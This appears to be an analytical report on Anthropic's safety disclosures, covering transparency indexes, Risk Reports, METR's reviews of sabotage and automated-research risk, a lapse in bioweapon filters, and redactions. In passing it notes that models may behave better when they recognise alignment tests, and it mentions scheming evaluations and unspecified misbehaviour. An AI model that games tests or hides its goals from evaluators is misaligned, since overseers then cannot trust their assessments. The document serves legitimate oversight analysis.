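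The criticism of Anthropic's explanations is more convincing than the criticism of its elicitation. The gap between Anthropic's scores and METR's may have a good explanation, such as a different time limit, and a single comparison doesn't show that Anthropic generally underestimated its models. But nobody outside the company can tell from a list of scores and unexplained thresholds why Sonnet 4 was safe enough for ASL-2. The critic thought this problem would be easy to fix, because companies would only have to write down how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

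One reader replied in defense of Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests rarely require a model to remember a long project or keep learning as it works. A model can therefore score well and still be of limited use to someone trying to build a weapon, so the reader thought Anthropic was right not to treat high scores as proof of danger. The reader still couldn't see why Anthropic had judged one Claude 4 model potentially dangerous and the other not.

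The critique also matters less for Opus 4's biological weapons results than for Sonnet 4's. Opus 4 had the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so its release depended only on the finding that it was below the next threshold. Sonnet 4 had only the ASL-2 safeguards, so the unexplained conclusion about it matters more.

### Scores in the wider indexes

Two regular indexes also grade Anthropic's openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), assessed 13 companies and used Claude 4 as Anthropic's model. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gives nine companies letter grades in six areas. The newest edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

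| Index and area | Anthropic's result | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, overall | 46 out of 100 | 4th of 13 |
| Transparency Index, risks | 60% | Joint 2nd, with OpenAI and AI21 Labs |
| Transparency Index, safeguards built into the model | 80% | Joint 1st, with IBM and OpenAI |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C+ | 1st of 9 |
| AI Safety Index, information sharing | B+ | 1st |
| AI Safety Index, risk assessment | C+ | Same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
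| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | B- | 1st |

Anthropic's total in the Transparency Index fell by five points from 2024 to 2025, while the average score fell from 58 to about 41. It is hard to say how much of this reflects less disclosure, because Wan and colleagues made several of the questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. Anthropic also prepared its own submission in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers gathered the information themselves, and companies that write their own submissions tend to score higher. Among the six companies in all three editions, Anthropic rose from the lower half of the ranking in 2023 to second place in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

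The overall score is a poor guide to whether Anthropic kept its promise, because about a third of the questions concern things Anthropic never promised to summarise under its Responsible Scaling Policy. These questions cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, and Anthropic scored at most three points out of 34 on them.

A much more relevant question in the index is whether a company tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results at the time of release. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs earned the point. This is the best independent evidence that Anthropic published on time for at least one release, although the question covers risks in general and doesn't require a conclusion about the policy's thresholds. Anthropic was also one of only three companies to publish evidence of how well its model-level safeguards worked. Only IBM published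 the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests; Anthropic did not.

The AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first but is less informative about the promise. Anthropic's B+ for "information sharing" is based on ten items, including whether companies publish their system prompts (the standing instructions they give a model), sign international commitments and support AI regulation. None of the items covers whether a company publishes its capability tests with each release.

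The "risk assessment" area is more relevant because it covers dangerous-capability tests and how openly companies describe their methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. For this part, however, the Future of Life Institute used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after the promise had ended. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Another complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The institute also noted that Anthropic had run a trial with human participants for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, from winter 2025.

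SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It mainly rates the quality of the policy, so a company could score well for a strong promise that it later fails to keep. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators for its own "safety frameworks" area but left the grading to its panel. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies, but criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause development.

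None of these reviewers checked each Anthropic release for summaries of its Capability Report and Safeguards Report. A high rank is also weak evidence that Anthropic published these summaries, because most competitors disclosed less and had made different promises.

### How far secrecy explains the gaps

Anthropic's policy allowed it to leave out sensitive details, and some of the information reviewers wanted could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggested that this might explain two of the gaps they found. The sensitivity of the information justifies some omissions better than others.

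Publishing a sample question about biological weapons might reveal dangerous information, but companies can reduce that risk by removing the pathogen's name and other sensitive details, as OpenAI did in a 2024 report. The question could also end up in a model's training data and make the test less reliable, though one question out of 33 would have little effect.

Companies have a better case for keeping the full details of elicitation secret, because precise instructions for getting the most dangerous help out of a model would be useful to an attacker and may also be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues proposed that companies show these details to an independent third party, which could then publicly confirm that the testing was sound. Under their scoring, a company could already get credit for information it withheld as sensitive if a third party vouched for it. The case for secrecy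 doesn't extend to basic facts such as how many attempts a model had at an AI research task.

To explain what would change its conclusion, Anthropic could say which tests mattered most and roughly what combination of results would have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3. Neither would require it to describe how to make a weapon. But a very exact description of the line between safe and dangerous could reveal part of its confidential list of weapons-related capabilities.

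Security measures are sensitive because thieves could study them. Wan and colleagues argued that companies could disclose the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. They noted that Anthropic, which cites security as a reason for withholding other information, had disclosed enough about protecting its model weights to earn the point.

Security concerns can't plausibly justify some of the gaps. Anthropic could have said how many of the three simulated networks Opus 4 had beaten, since the equivalent result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already public. It could also have explained why its AI research scores weren't comparable with METR's, and why it was again reporting LAB-Bench results against a threshold after saying the test could no longer rule out danger.

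## Risk Reports since February 2026 and the reviewers who saw the private versions

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promised summaries with Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of its models together. METR has reviewed parts of these reports after reading private versions, so it can point out where the public text left out something important.

### Old and new duties

The table compares the old promise with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

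| Duty | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main publication | Summaries of the Capability and Safeguards Reports | A Risk Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Timing | On deployment | Every three to six months |
| Much more capable or riskier new model | Same promise | A separate analysis, which can be in a system card; 30-day limit for internal models |
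| Minimum content | None | Threats, evidence, safeguards, reasoning, overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Omissions | Anthropic could leave out sensitive details without saying where | Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason |
| Outside review of the content | None | Mandatory only if the report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted" |

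The new policy requires much more content. Anthropic must explain how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards relate to each other, which critics had found missing from the system cards. It must also report notable cases where its safeguards changed or fell short of what an earlier report described. The policy is also clearer about internal models, since a Risk Report must cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

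The timing is looser, because a new model requires a separate analysis only if Anthropic itself decides that it is "significantly" more capable or riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) compared new public models with those in the latest Risk Report. Since a revision in May, Anthropic has compared a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in system cards, so fewer releases require a separate analysis.

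The duty to disclose redactions first appeared in version 3.4, although Anthropic wrote that its February report already met it. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether to agree with its conclusions. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgement. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full text to object if the judgement is wrong. Version 3.0 gave the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 guarantees only that at least 200 employees will receive it.

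A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. When both conditions hold, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must receive an almost unredacted report. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on the redactions, and the reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

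### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of a collective action problem. Under the old policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It came to believe that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

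This argument explains why Anthropic no longer wants to bind itself to a pause, but not why it stopped promising a summary with each release, since a company can publish summaries whether or not its competitors do. Anthropic gave a more relevant reason in the changelog of version 3.4, which says it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. Replacing the summaries with such reports is reasonable as long as Anthropic keeps publishing system cards when it releases models.

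The person who led the rewrite said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they had pushed for the change for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. They also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

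In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind after the August one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. His approval assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

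### When the reports came out

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, at most nine days after releasing the model and while the old promise was still in force. That promise probably didn't require the report, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold and so didn't have to make a written case on misalignment. But when it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised sabotage reports for clearly stronger models.

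The first company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, already existed when version 3.0 took effect. The second came out on 14 August. If the first appeared with the new policy on 24 February, Anthropic published the second ten days before the six-month deadline. The August report covers the company's models and activities up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap version 3.4 allows.

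Anthropic released seven models between the two reports, from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 5, and readers had to rely on system cards during those months. A system card can also serve as the separate analysis of a riskier model. For example, Anthropic used the 9 November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 to assess whether that model had crossed the threshold for automated research.

### METR's first reviews

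Before the Risk Reports began, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR (2025) reviewed the report that October.

METR read an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, along with other internal material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

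METR was harsher in May about the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could automate all of it.

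METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic then revised the section, and METR reviewed the new text but recommended that people read its first review.

The revised section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. The later rule on redactions has a gap here, because it requires Anthropic to disclose each passage it removes from a report but not to notify readers of evidence that was never in the text.

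These reviews also take time. The review dated May 8 came more than ten weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and by then Anthropic had released two newer models.

### The filters that were not running

Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for biological-weapons content had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious traffic, and many outside vendors did not screen their workers well enough to make up for it.

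Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it thought the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

The gap opened in the month that Anthropic published its two ASL-3 reports. The figures in those reports, such as the 99.7% of test attacks that the classifiers blocked, measure how well the classifiers worked when they were running, but not how much of the traffic they covered. While the gap was open, Anthropic released all six models that it placed under ASL-3 before version 3.0 and stated that the safeguards for Opus 4.5 were appropriate.

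The old policy let Anthropic use access controls and monitoring instead of the usual filters for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. That exception is hard to apply here because the monitoring was off and the screening was often weak. Anthropic seems to have fallen short of its own standard for this traffic without knowing it.

Anthropic now says that the February Risk Report also did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A summary can therefore be faithful to the internal report and still be wrong, because the people who wrote it did not know about the problem. An outside reviewer who reads only the private version would probably miss the problem too.

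Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a mistake that outsiders were unlikely to find, but it could have done so sooner. The gap ended in April, but Anthropic did not mention it on its updates page in May, and the public learned of it four months after the fix. Version 3 allows this delay, since under it Anthropic generally reports such deviations in the next Risk Report.

### What the public version left out about faster research

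METR published two reviews of the August report, on very different terms. The first, dated 20 October, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. The policy gives Anthropic no power as strong as a veto in a mandatory review.

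The section they reviewed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment risk as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

METR had much better access for the second review. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a commitment by Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to host evaluators with employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and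 the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

This second review covered the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 81. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

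In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions and showed that the private one was less definite. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

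The public wording, "less than two", was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97, which is almost at the threshold, or 1.3, which is far from it. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the vaguer wording, because METR published the 1.97 figure in November under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic could presumably have given readers a similar figure in August.

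METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

### The evidence METR could not publish

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses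 of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

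Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Competitors would value details of how a leading company speeds up its research, and if they copied the methods, the whole industry would move faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

Readers lose a lot by not seeing the hidden evidence, because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers can only take METR's judgement on trust, and can't see why another expert might reach a different answer. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers both a slight speed-up and an alarming one, so the hidden evidence could substantially change a reader's conclusion.

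Redactions matter less in some reports. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

The August Risk Report contains a smaller dispute of the same kind. Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the section on misalignment was misleading or too heavily redacted. The Next Web reported that the model found the section largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. The model suggested publishing a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A company's own model is not an independent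 reviewer, but its review did tell readers that something important was missing.

### Whether outside review is now mandatory

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold for automated research. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

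The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic must get an external review. The rule applies when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". On a narrow reading, no current model has crossed it, so no review is required yet. However, the threshold can also be met through the pace of progress across the whole company, and no single model can cross it that way. If Anthropic could declare the threshold met and still say that none of its models was highly capable, the rule would require no review in the situation the company wrote it for.

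At this threshold, external review is required only if somebody at Anthropic or the Trust also judges the Risk Report significantly redacted. The policy's table of plans seems to go further, because it lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" with no condition about redactions. But a footnote describes the plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so the stricter rule still governs. METR's experience in November makes a judgement of significant redaction plausible for any report that relies on the same evidence.

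Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and further reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The August report came out before the determination, so the rule could first apply to the next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027.
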